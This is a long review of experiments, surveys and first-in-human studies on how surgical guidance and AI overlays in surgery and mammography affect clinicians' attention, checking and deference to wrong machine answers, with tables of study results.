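People concentrating on one thing often fail to notice something unexpected in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews four experiments that tested whether surgical guidance makes this effect worse.

In the first study, Dixon and colleagues asked 32 surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope to a target inside a cadaver's head. Some saw ordinary video, while others saw augmented video with the carotid arteries and optic nerves outlined. The researchers had left a screw in the cavity and draped the optic nerve into the sinus, where an instrument could damage it. Participants with the augmented view steered more accurately, but only one of 15 noticed either problem, compared with 12 of 17 with the ordinary view. A gap that large would arise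 by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments.

Dixon and colleagues then compared an augmented view with an ordinary view plus a second monitor showing the same navigation information. Marcus and colleagues gave medical students and junior doctors a model head containing a stray surgical clip, and tried several kinds of guidance. Hughes-Hallett and colleagues had surgeons and surgical residents watch a recorded operation in which a swab lay at the edge of the picture and a suture in the middle. The table shows how many participants noticed each object. The overlay column combines three types of overlay for Marcus and colleagues and two for Hughes-Hallett and colleagues.

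| Experiment | Unexpected object | No guidance | Guidance on a separate screen | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, first | Screw | 7 of 17 | – | 1 of 15 |
| Dixon and colleagues, first | Displaced optic nerve | 7 of 17 | – | 0 of 15 |
| Dixon and colleagues, second | Screw | – | 15 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Dixon and colleagues, second | Displaced optic nerve | – | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
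| Marcus and colleagues | Surgical clip | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 30 |
| Hughes-Hallett and colleagues | Swab at the edge | 7 of 24 | – | 12 of 49 |
| Hughes-Hallett and colleagues | Suture in the middle | 22 of 24 | – | 44 of 49 |

The results from Marcus and colleagues suggest that guidance on a separate screen can distract people about as much as lines drawn over the live picture. The difference between the two displays in Dixon's second experiment (15 against 8 for the screw) could be due to chance. Almost nobody in that experiment noticed the displaced nerve with either display. Perhaps both kinds of guidance drew attention away from it, although Hults and colleagues suggest that the nerve may have been less conspicuous than before.

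Hughes-Hallett and colleagues found no effect of the overlay, but how busy participants were did matter. When participants had to count the movements of two instruments, 3 of 39 noticed the swab, compared with 16 of 34 who simply watched. They argue that guidance caused trouble in Dixon's experiments because participants also had to keep a tracked probe within the camera's view. This supports the attention account, in which other work crowds out monitoring. The studies may also have differed because people watching a recording had no use for the overlay and may have paid it little attention, whereas those steering an endoscope depended on it.

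Hults and colleagues also criticize the methods. Dixon's team asked four questions, from "Did you notice anything unusual?" to whether the participant had seen a screw, but did not specify which answer counted. Only 4 of the 32 participants in the first experiment answered yes to the general question. Using two objects also makes the result harder to interpret, because someone who spots the screw may start looking for other oddities. That matters more for a theory of attention than for the patient, who is no better off if the surgeon missed the nerve for another reason.

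As in the search for hidden military targets, the guidance was right, and people missed something it did not cover. Surgeons who don't expect an outline to be misplaced may miss the error for the same reason they missed the stray screw, although it should be easier to notice because they are already looking at the outline. Skill may help little. Hults and colleagues cite an analysis of 38 articles in which tests of attention and memory barely predicted who would notice an unexpected object, and the surgical experiments included too few experts to show whether skill helps. Experts may do better when experience has taught them to expect a particular fault.

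### AI outlines on surgical images

In *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to an AI-drawn outline, which can mark the wrong tissue. Surgeons reach the pituitary gland through the nose and open a bony structure called the sella, which lies between the carotid arteries. If they mistake its edge, they may cut an artery.

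The 24 participants, all from one London centre, each outlined the sella on six images from real operations. The AI's outline then appeared over their own, and they could change theirs or leave it. Khan and colleagues scored each outline against one that several surgeons had agreed on. The score was twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match scored 100%.

| Group (six people each) | Score alone | Score after seeing the AI's outline | Outlines changed |
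|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 66.2% | 78.9% | 25 of 36 |
| Junior trainees | 72.1% | 80.1% | 25 of 36 |
| Intermediate trainees | 71.6% | 76.3% | 12 of 36 |
| Experts | 73.4% | 74.5% | 14 of 36 |

The less experienced groups changed their outlines more often and gained more. The experts ended up scoring lower than the junior trainees, which is odd if the score measures knowledge of anatomy. A likely reason is that the researchers trained the AI on outlines agreed in the same way as those used for scoring. Anyone who copied the AI would move towards the drawing habits of the surgeons who agreed the outlines, as well as towards the true edge. Even the two consultants who reviewed the reference outlines matched each other by only 85.2% on a sample of images, so an expert who kept a slightly different outline may have been just as safe.

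Experts' outlines got worse on about 17% of images after they saw the AI's version, and students' got worse on about 22%. These figures are approximate because Khan and colleagues count more images with a changed score than with a changed outline. They did not examine why experts left most of their outlines unchanged. The experts may have compared the two outlines carefully and preferred their own, or they may have distrusted the AI and hardly looked at its version. The more experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI, and it is again unknown how much of this came from checking.

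A trial with a physical simulator came closer to a real operation. In *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery* (2026), 15 trainees and four expert neurosurgeons removed simulated tumours with and without a live AI overlay, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The surgeon controlled the overlay with a pedal, and the system displayed its confidence level. Technical skill scores averaged 19.79 with the overlay and 17.32 without it.

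The researchers attribute this gain mainly to the trainees, whose average rose from 16.60 to 19.20, and describe the experts' performance as high and stable. But the averages for trainees and for the whole group imply that the experts' average also rose, from about 20 to 22. Four experts are too few to tell whether they really improved, so the trial is weak evidence that only trainees benefit.

Workload was also higher with the overlay, at 26.42 against 22.26 without it. Some of the increase may come from the effort of comparing the outline with the tissue beneath it, which a surgeon who trusted the overlay completely might not have done. But operating the pedal and taking in a busier picture would also add to the load, and the workload score does not separate these causes. The researchers leave over-reliance for later study.

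Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, tested 20 surgeons with limited experience as lead operators on recordings of stomach cancer surgery. In one task, the surgeons watched a clip of 10 to 15 seconds and drew a line where they would cut near the pancreas. They then watched the clip again with the AI's colouring and drew a second line. The odds that expert raters would judge a line unsafe were about 75% lower with AI. As in the sella experiment, the AI version always came second, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the operation twice.

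In the other task, surgeons stopped a video once they were confident that they had found the common hepatic artery. They stopped it 9.5 seconds sooner with AI, and were right every time with or without it. Yet the AI was not good at outlining that artery. On test images, its outline and the correct one overlapped on only 28% of the total area they covered. If the two outlines were the same size, less than half of the tissue the AI coloured was artery. Even a slightly misplaced outline greatly reduces the overlap on a thin vessel, so the colouring may still have been a good hint about where to look. The surgeons may then have confirmed the artery by eye.

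The time saved is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the overlay helped surgeons find the artery sooner and they still examined it as carefully, they lost nothing by being faster. If the colouring made them confident and they stopped checking sooner, they had less time to notice a mistake. As long as everyone finds the right artery, the results can't show which of these happened.

### How the test setting changes behaviour

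A simulated operation can leave out the conditions that make checking hard. Khan and colleagues chose images with little blood or blur, so participants could see most of the sella's edge for themselves. Blood over the edge can hamper both the AI and the surgeon's check, so tests on clear images may overestimate how well both would perform in the operating room.

Whether participants handle the equipment themselves also matters. In the three experiments where they steered an endoscope or probe, they noticed poorly when they had guidance, while in the one where they watched a recording, an overlay made no difference. Working equipment also introduces faults. The false stops in Leipzig happened because the camera lost sight of the drill, which could not have happened in a study that used still images.

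Participants seem to take good simulations seriously. When the novices in Leipzig worked unaided on the difficult second half of the operation, their blood pressure rose well above its starting level, even though the patient was plastic. But they also knew that researchers were watching, which may make people more careful. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists missed fewer cancers in the laboratory than in their normal work, although cancer was also far more common among the laboratory cases.

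Novelty may also bias the results towards more checking. Most participants were using the system for the first time, or nearly so, and had not had a long run of uneventful operations with it. The participants were also not in a hurry. The researchers compared different kinds of guidance, and in one case busy and idle observers, but they did not compare rushed surgeons with unhurried ones.

### The missing test

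None of these papers describes planting an error in the guidance. Dixon and colleagues, Marcus and colleagues and Hughes-Hallett and colleagues planted surprises in the patient, while the AI studies used mistakes the software happened to make. This is the main gap in the evidence from simulated operations, because when the guidance is right, a surgeon who compares every outline with the tissue can get the same score as one who follows the outlines without checking.

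The study of navigated drilling by Hofer and colleagues comes closest to showing whether an experienced surgeon would notice a registration error and stop, because the drill damaged the facial nerve only when the registration was less accurate. But the study tested the registration methods, and the people drilling were novices under the machine's control, so it provides little evidence about what an experienced surgeon would have done.

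A simulator makes the missing test fairly easy to run, since no patient can be harmed. Researchers could let surgeons complete several operations with accurate guidance and then shift the display by 2, 4 or 6 mm, as a knocked reference frame might. They would record each landmark the surgeon touched, each look at the navigation screen, and how far the drill went before the surgeon stopped. Half of the surgeons would work under a time limit or with simulated bleeding. Some operations should have no shift, so that the researchers could count false suspicions as well as missed errors.

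## Radiology studies that plant wrong machine answers

For more than twenty years, radiology researchers have tested how wrong machine answers affect radiologists' readings. Simulated surgery still lacks such a test. The researchers pick cases with known outcomes, make sure the machine's answer is wrong for some of them, and have radiologists read the cases with the answers displayed. If the radiologists also read the cases without the machine, comparing the two sets of readings shows how far the wrong answers misled them. These tests are easy to run because many radiologists can read the same mammogram, and biopsies or later scans have already shown which patients were ill.

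In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, deciding each time whether the patient needed a CT scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three they saw sham AI results, which the researchers had made wrong for 12 patients, with eight false alarms and four misses.

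Researchers who invent errors can choose their number and type, but real software may fail differently. They can instead run a real system on archived images and select the cases it got wrong. Those cases are often faint or odd tumours that people miss too, so the study also needs readings made without the machine to distinguish radiologists who were misled from those who faced a hard case.

### Cancers without a mark

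Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied how often people miss a cancer that CAD has missed. They chose mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. In 20 of those 30, the software had marked nothing or only the wrong places. All twenty film readers had used the software in an earlier trial, where it failed on roughly 30% of cancers. To hide the higher failure rate, the researchers kept the number of cases and the number of correctly marked cancers close to those in the earlier trial.

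The readers recalled a surprisingly low 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. To check whether the cases were simply difficult, the researchers had 19 other readers look at the same mammograms without CAD. These readers recalled significantly more of the cancers, and the difference was greatest for cancers that CAD had failed to mark. The readers with CAD had been told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, but this didn't fully protect them from CAD's errors.

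The study did not randomly assign readers to use CAD, so the two groups may have differed in skill. But the group with CAD did worse despite having more radiologists (12 of 20 readers, compared with six of 19 in the group without it), which one would expect to help.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by testing the same people twice. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity on these cancers (the share they recalled) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

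The set also included 14 healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked. With the AI, the readers' median specificity (the share of healthy women they did not recall) rose from 21% to 39%, even though obeying the marks would have meant recalling more of these women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example that suggests why. The AI had put three marks on a healthy woman's mammogram, two with a suspicion score of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when unaided, but only two did with the AI. A low score beside a mark may reassure a reader who was already worried, so a mark that the researchers count as a false alarm can make a recall less likely.

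Both changes were towards fewer recalls, so some of the fall in sensitivity could reflect a general reluctance to recall anyone once the AI was on, rather than trust in the AI about a particular breast. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, draw this distinction between an AI moving a reader's threshold towards its own, which trades one kind of error for another, and an AI adding errors of every kind. They think a screening programme might make good use of the first effect but should avoid the second. Results for the 26 cancers that the AI did mark would help to separate the two effects in Taib's experiment, because a higher threshold should have made readers miss some of those as well.

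Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found a clear shift in threshold. Three breast radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. Two of the radiologists read each mammogram and discussed it if either had flagged it.

With AI, the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. They found 23 fewer cancers and recalled 71 fewer healthy women. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, so both of the radiologists' figures moved closer to the AI's.

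Without AI, readers in the study recalled a third of the healthy women, too many for any screening programme. When other radiologists had first read the same mammograms in routine screening, where cancer is rare, their sensitivity was 61% and their specificity 98%. The difference looks like the rare-target effect in reverse, although the study's readers also lacked earlier images and patient histories. Part of the AI's effect was to reduce this over-recall, which the test set had probably caused, and there would be less of it to reduce in ordinary screening.

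### Wrong categories

In the best-known of these experiments, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which rises from clearly normal to highly suspicious. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

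Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the machine's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

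The 80% and 20% accuracy figures come from different mammograms, the first from those with correct suggestions and the second from the 12 with wrong ones. Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes that the researchers acknowledged not measuring how the radiologists performed without AI. The gap therefore combines help from the right suggestions with harm from the wrong ones. If inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% correctly by themselves, for example, the right suggestions added 20 points and the wrong ones took away 40. The harm was still large unless the 12 mislabelled mammograms were much harder than the rest.

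An error rate of 30% is far higher than a hospital would accept, and it could bias the result either way. Radiologists who keep seeing bad suggestions may notice that the system is poor and become more careful than they would be in a clinic. But the system had just been right ten times in a row. By Laplace's rule, a radiologist who had checked all ten would put the chance of an error at 1 in 12, and so would start out trusting the system too much. The error rate also determines how much harm a given amount of bias does. If radiologists get 80% of the mislabelled cases wrong, an aid that mislabels 30% of mammograms leads to wrong grades on 24% of all mammograms. If they trusted a better aid no more than this one, an aid that mislabels 3% would lead to wrong grades on 2.4%, but they would probably trust it more.

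Because the aid was simulated, it could also be wrong on mammograms that real software would have graded correctly. Anyone who looks properly at a clear-cut case should easily catch the aid's mistake, so readers' errors on such cases would be strong evidence of bias, but of a kind that might rarely arise in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats findings from simulated reading experiments as hypotheses for further testing. That seems right for the size of the effect, though its existence is harder to doubt.

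An experiment led by Filippo Pesapane made the errors more realistic by altering the output of a working AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the AI's advice came first, the radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When the advice came after their own first reading, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%).

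The second figure is more convincing evidence of deference, because a radiologist who changes a correct answer to match the AI has very likely deferred to it, while one who sees the AI's advice first may choose a neighbouring category without being influenced. Changing a correct answer is close to what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, since the radiologist already had contrary evidence. Reading the image first is therefore not a reliable safeguard, because radiologists can still abandon what they found.

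### What experience protects against

Experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better in both Dratsch's and Pesapane's studies. In Pesapane's study, the least experienced group followed advice that was shown first 42% of the time, compared with 30% for the most experienced group, but each group had only two people.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) found a sharper difference. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without a commercial AI. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless structure, such as a loop in a vessel. The three residents rated these places as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with the false marks. Three board-certified radiologists gave that rating 18 times without AI and 14 times with it,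 a drop that could be chance, and three neuroradiologists gave it 19 times in both conditions.

The residents also gained the most from the AI. They found every aneurysm with it and 69% without it (36 against 25 detections across all residents). But they also recommended 12 more follow-up MRIs for places the AI had falsely marked. That trade-off looks reasonable when half of the scans have an aneurysm, as in the study, but aneurysms are much rarer in practice. If 2% of people have one, an AI with the accuracy that Kim and colleagues assume would be right about roughly one marked scan in ten. For every 100 marked scans, residents who behaved as they did in the study would find about three more aneurysms and recommend about 36 more MRIs.

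Some radiologists may recognize that a mark is false and act on it anyway. Two of the nine said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they did not believe, because of the possible legal consequences. An experiment that records only what readers think they see will not measure this behavior.

Kim and colleagues did not test how readers responded when the software failed to mark an aneurysm. Many of their readers assumed that the makers had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might miss. Experience may help much less when software misses a lesion. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and their sensitivity still fell by almost half when the AI missed the cancer.

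Older data suggest that CAD can do the most harm to the best readers. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the trial in which Alberdi's first group had taken part. In that trial, 50 people read 180 mammograms with and without CAD, which made no significant difference on average. The reanalysis found that CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 weaker readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, most of which the software had marked, but lowered the sensitivity of the six best readers by 14.5 points on the 15 hardest cancers.

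The researchers set the boundaries between these groups after seeing the data, and the true loss for the best readers could be anywhere from 3 to 26 points. Luck may also explain some of the loss, since the top six readers in one session probably had a good day and would tend to do a little worse in the next, with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. For the cancers, luck should have had the opposite effect, since cases that many readers happened to miss without CAD ought to look easier the next time.

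Experience may mainly protect against false marks, which would reconcile these results. A false mark gives the expert a place to examine, and a neuroradiologist who examines it can recognise a vessel loop. A missing mark gives no such prompt, so the expert's knowledge helps only if they search the area anyway. This is a conjecture, because the groups had only two, three and six readers. A study that gave both kinds of error to both novices and experts would test it.

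### Where readers look, and for how long

Eye tracking can show whether a reader who missed an unmarked cancer never looked at it, or looked at it and let it pass. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine sorted the lung nodules that radiologists missed on chest X-rays. They called a miss a search error if the reader's gaze never settled near the nodule, a recognition error if it settled there for less than 0.6 seconds, and a decision error if it settled there for longer. About 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors, so even without a machine, radiologists had looked at most of the nodules they missed.

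Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, found that radiologists using AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas of a mammogram and less time looking at the rest of the breast. The study included 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, according to Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*. *Sharper Screening AI Boosts Radiologist Accuracy and Focus* reports that their gaze still covered as much of the breast as before, so they seem to have kept looking everywhere, but more briefly where the AI had marked nothing. Their overall accuracy improved, as expected when the AI is usually right, but that is weak evidence of how well they detected cancers in the areas they looked at more briefly.

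Taib and colleagues also tracked their readers' eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 when unaided. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that reduced search effort led to the undetected cancers. The change looks too small to explain them, because it amounts to about 13 fixations instead of 14 over 30 seconds, while the share of cancers found dropped by almost half. The missing fixation could have been the one on the tumour, which an average over the whole image would not show. If it wasn't, many readers must have looked at the tumour and decided against recall.

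The researchers also report that the readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. The readers could not know when that was, so unless the result is due to chance, these cases must have differed visibly, such as by having lower scores or fewer marks. Applying Kundel and Nodine's three categories to the tumours would be more informative than counting fixations across the breast.

Where readers look also doesn't establish how they are using the AI's mark. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When AI and radiologists miss the same thing*, the researcher Mehrizi describes radiologists who look at the AI's suggestions, look beyond them, or actively look against them.

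Reading time is a rougher measure, because a correct mark saves searching, so faster reading isn't necessarily less careful. Kim's radiologists averaged 136 seconds per scan with AI and 179 without it, even though half of the scans carried a false mark that they should have needed time to reject. Gommers and colleagues found no difference in reading time. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13 with AI, but the radiologists also overlooked 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it.

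Readers in all of these studies could set their own pace. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial that predicts the usual time pressures on clinicians will compound errors from automation bias. That is plausible, but the pathologists did not follow wrong advice more often with a ten-second limit than without one. Nobody seems to have repeated that comparison with planted errors on mammograms.

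### Why readers change their answers

Researchers can also ask people why they deferred to the machine. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten radiology residents grade 223 breasts, then reassess them four weeks later with the AI's output and their own first answers in view. Whenever they changed a category or their confidence in it, they had to choose a reason from a short list.

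The residents changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings. In 79 of these, they said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and in 70, that they trusted the AI over their own first judgement. They gave other or unclear reasons for the remaining 67. Only the first reason describes a check, in which the mark led the reader back to the image. By their own account, the residents made about a third of the changes on trust alone, and people may be reluctant to admit that.

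Of the residents' 216 changes, 131 moved closer to the grade that two experts had agreed on and 80 moved further away. The pathologists, by contrast, had lost slightly more than they gained when they replaced their own answers with the AI's. But the residents had no second reading without AI, and people may correct some of their own mistakes just by looking again. Cîrlig and colleagues also planted no errors, so the split between better and worse grades reflects how often this AI happened to be right.

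Confidence rose much more than accuracy. The share of readings in which residents gave one of the top two confidence ratings rose from 70% to 81%, while exact agreement with the experts rose from 46.6% to 47.6%. When residents changed only their confidence, they attributed the change to trust in the AI 83% of the time. The AI had analysed only the flat images, whereas the residents also had tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin layers. Even so, they often took the AI's agreement as a reason to feel surer, and feeling surer gives a reader less reason to check the next case.

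The study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues shows that deferring to the AI can help when readers are unsure. After seeing the AI's output, the two readers changed 66 and 102 assessments from suspicious to normal, but only two and four from normal to suspicious. Nearly all of the changes to normal were on mammograms the readers had placed in the middle category, where they were least sure. About two-thirds of these women turned out to be healthy.

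That average combines very different results for different kinds of finding. When the readers had seen an asymmetry, an area denser than the same area in the other breast, 30 of their 34 changes to normal were right. When they had seen calcifications, tiny specks of calcium, they rarely gave way to the AI, but 12 of the 17 women whose result they changed to normal had cancer. Advising these readers to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would have made them worse at judging one of the two kinds of finding.

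### Overruling a machine that is right

Experts can also reject correct advice. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, calls this algorithmic aversion and treats it as the opposite of automation bias. It tends to be hard to detect in studies that plant errors, because they are designed to reward scepticism.

Dratsch's results contain some evidence of it. Even when the suggestion was correct, radiologists gave a different, incorrect grade about a fifth of the time. The table converts the percentages into numbers of cases, on the assumption that the figures for correct suggestions apply to the 28 correct suggestions in the main set. The last two rows show hypothetical readers for comparison.

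| Reader | Correct when the suggestion was right (28 cases) | Correct when it was wrong (12 cases) | Total correct (40 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 22.3 | 2.4 | 24.7 |
| Moderately experienced | 22.8 | 3.0 | 25.7 |
| Very experienced | 23.0 | 5.5 | 28.5 |
| Always follows the suggestion | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Ignores it and is right 70% of the time | 19.6 | 8.4 | 28 |

By total score, the very experienced radiologists did barely better than someone who copied every suggestion without opening the image, or someone who never looked at the suggestions. The three need different help: the copier needs to start checking, and the person who ignores the aid would gain most from using it. The very experienced radiologists lost about five cases by departing from good suggestions and more than six on bad ones, so they could improve on both. In the table, experience added less than one correct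 case when the suggestion was right and about three when it was wrong.

Users lose more by overruling a machine when it is more accurate. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had access left most of its advantage unused. The task was not spatial, however, and some of these doctors may have asked the model poor questions rather than rejected good answers.

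Counting cases also ignores that some errors are worse than others. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the AI flagged only 15 healthy women, but the radiologists using it recalled 53, so they must have overruled a correct all-clear at least 38 times. By the same reasoning, they caught at least 23 cancers that the AI had missed. In a set where half of the women have cancer, catching those 23 cancers is worth 38 needless recalls. If 1% of 10,000 women had cancer and the radiologists overruled the AI at these minimum rates, they would catch about six extra cancers and recall about 1,000 healthy women. Radiologists in real screening recall far fewer women, so they would avoid most of those needless recalls, but they would probably also catch fewer of the cancers the AI missed.

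## Surveys, observation and incident reports

Experiments with planted errors test experts who know researchers are studying them. Evidence about ordinary operations comes from questionnaires, the few studies that observed guidance in use on patients, and records of failures. Almost none of it includes a count of checks, so it is mostly indirect evidence about checking.

### What surgeons say they do

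For their German survey, Bahner-Heyne and colleagues sent five questionnaires to the clinical head of each of 292 hospitals, who passed them on to surgeons with experience of navigation. The 213 surgeons who replied, from 94 hospitals, based their answers on their last five navigated operations. Of these, 81.4% said they usually recheck the system repeatedly during long operations, and 96.8% said they check it before particularly critical steps.

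The survey paper describes the other 42 surgeons (19.6%; the published percentages add up to 101) as making no further check after calibration. But only seven surgeons (3.2%) said they make no check even before a critical step, so the description must be wrong for at least 35 of the 42, who skip routine checks but still check before critical steps. The cost-benefit rule predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence against the attention account. Surgeons who forget a check because they are busy with a bleeding vessel may never notice that they forgot it, and would still describe checking as their usual practice.

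The answers also leave out most of what determines whether a check works. "Repeatedly" could mean twice in six hours or every twenty minutes. Touching the bridge of the nose and touching bone beside the target would both count as checking, although a check at the nose may miss an error of several millimetres at the back of the head. Hospital heads also chose who received the questionnaire, and may have favoured surgeons who were keen on the technology or known to be careful.

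On average, the surgeons were very confident that they would quickly notice a malfunction, and only ten (4.7%) expressed doubts. They had little basis for judging this, because surgeons remember the faults they noticed but have no record of the ones they missed. Experience can therefore make almost anyone feel skilled at spotting errors. Perwög and colleagues missed a shift of up to 10 mm while measuring navigation accuracy, and found it only when they re-examined the data. The surgeons also expected navigation to harm novices' skills but not their own. This may be true, since they had learned to operate without it, but people also tend to believe such flattering things about themselves.

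Fifteen surgeons (7%) said they would follow the display if it contradicted their own assessment. Following it need not be a mistake, because a surgeon who has lost their bearings may be less accurate than the machine. But the figure probably understates how often surgeons would defer to the display. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, radiologists who had already reached the right answer abandoned it for the AI's wrong one in 34% of readings. That percentage is a share of decisions rather than people, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, the conflict is explicit in a questionnaire, which is rare in real cases. A surgeon who sees a 3 mm mismatch must first decide whether it is a conflict.

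The survey found no change in overall workload with navigation. Surgeons reported less effort and frustration, but more mental demand and time pressure. None of the questions about trust and reliance covered whether surgeons skipped checks when short of time, so the survey shows that navigation can make them feel rushed but not how they respond. The survey is also 17 years old, and Bahner-Heyne and colleagues regarded the answers as a first screening for problems. They thought the minority who rarely check was large enough to justify making checks compulsory.

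### An AI overlay in real operations

The London group that tested AI outlines of the sella on still images and on a simulator has since used a live overlay on patients. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight people with pituitary tumours, all under one attending surgeon. The system ran in six of the operations. In the other two, both on the same day, the computer failed to start properly.

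The team designed the display to be unobtrusive. The surgeon operated from the usual monitor, and the overlay appeared on a second screen, which the team otherwise rarely used, only after someone pressed a foot pedal. It drew outlines instead of filling structures with colour, and a second pedal added the software's confidence as a percentage. The team turned the overlay on just before opening the bone and the membrane behind it, when they also routinely use image guidance and a Doppler probe.

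This is a nearly ideal moment for an independent check. The overlay relies on the endoscope's video, which the other two instruments don't use, so an error in one need not affect the others. Khan and colleagues measured whether the system worked, whether it distracted anyone and whether the team liked it, but they did not report how often the surgeon compared the overlay with the other instruments, or whether having it reduced use of the Doppler probe.

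The surgeon had good reason to compare them. On video from 13 patients not used in training, the software found 88.0% of the sella's area but only 13.6% of the area of the carotid arteries, and 54.3% of the area it marked as carotid was correct. If the carotids took up 5% of the picture, a mark would raise the chance that a given spot is carotid from 5% to 54%, but the absence of a mark would lower it only to 4.4%. The absence of a mark would therefore give a surgeon almost no evidence that tissue is safe.

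Measuring by area may somewhat understate how useful the software was, because a mark on the middle of an artery can alert a surgeon to the whole vessel. The team also expanded the training data and retrained the software between operating sessions, so these figures do not describe every version used. The table summarises how well the outlines fitted in the six operations.

| Operation | Structures outlined | Fit |
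|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sella only | Sella outline wrongly covered part of a carotid region |
| 4 | Sella and carotids | Sella accurate, but only the centre of the bulge over the carotid marked |
| 5 | Sella and carotids | Satisfactory |
| 6 | Sella and carotids | Both only partly correct |
| 7 | Sella (carotids not visible) | Correct in the centre, despite distorted anatomy |
| 8 | Sella and carotids | Sella accurate, carotids better than in the previous session |

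The error in the first operation was the most dangerous kind, because a sella outline that extends over an artery could lead the surgeon to cut there. No patient had a vessel or nerve injury. Khan and colleagues identified faults from the team's comments, observation in the operating room and later review of the video, so their list does not show which errors the surgeon noticed in time to act on. Instruments in the picture also distorted the outlines, so the overlay was least reliable when a tool was at the spot in question.

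The confidence percentage could not have warned the surgeon of a missed artery. The software averages its estimated probabilities over the region it has outlined, so the average excludes tissue it failed to outline. The average can also hide low confidence in one part of the outline. If the software gives 95% to nine-tenths of the sella outline and 60% to the tenth that lies over the carotid, the screen shows about 92%. Khan and colleagues say that the score indicates the model's confidence and does not directly measure accuracy. Surgeons could misread it, like the fiducial registration error, as a measure of accuracy at the place where they are about to cut.

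The researchers observed no significant distraction. Reviewers who did not know which recordings involved AI gave the surgical technique in the six operations an average of 27.2 out of 30. The two operations in which the system had failed to start scored 26 and 28. There is therefore no sign that the overlay changed how well the team operated, though an effect would be very hard to detect in so few cases. In an account co-written by the lead surgeon, the Pituitary Foundation, a patient charity, stresses that the study was not designed to show fewer complications.

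It is also too early to see checking fade. The overlay was new and often visibly wrong, a researcher was taking notes, and the team paid it extra attention when it first appeared and again when the carotids were added. The surgical team rated their trust in it at 4.3 out of 7. In the earlier example, a one-minute check stops being worthwhile after 158 clean checks. According to the Foundation, most surgeons do 10 to 20 pituitary operations a year, so a surgeon who checked the overlay once in each would need 8 to 16 years to reach that point. Operating so rarely may therefore protect surgeons against complacency, provided that they judge the overlay by their own experience and not by its reputation. Retraining the software between sessions is another reason to keep checking, since results from one version are weak evidence about the next.

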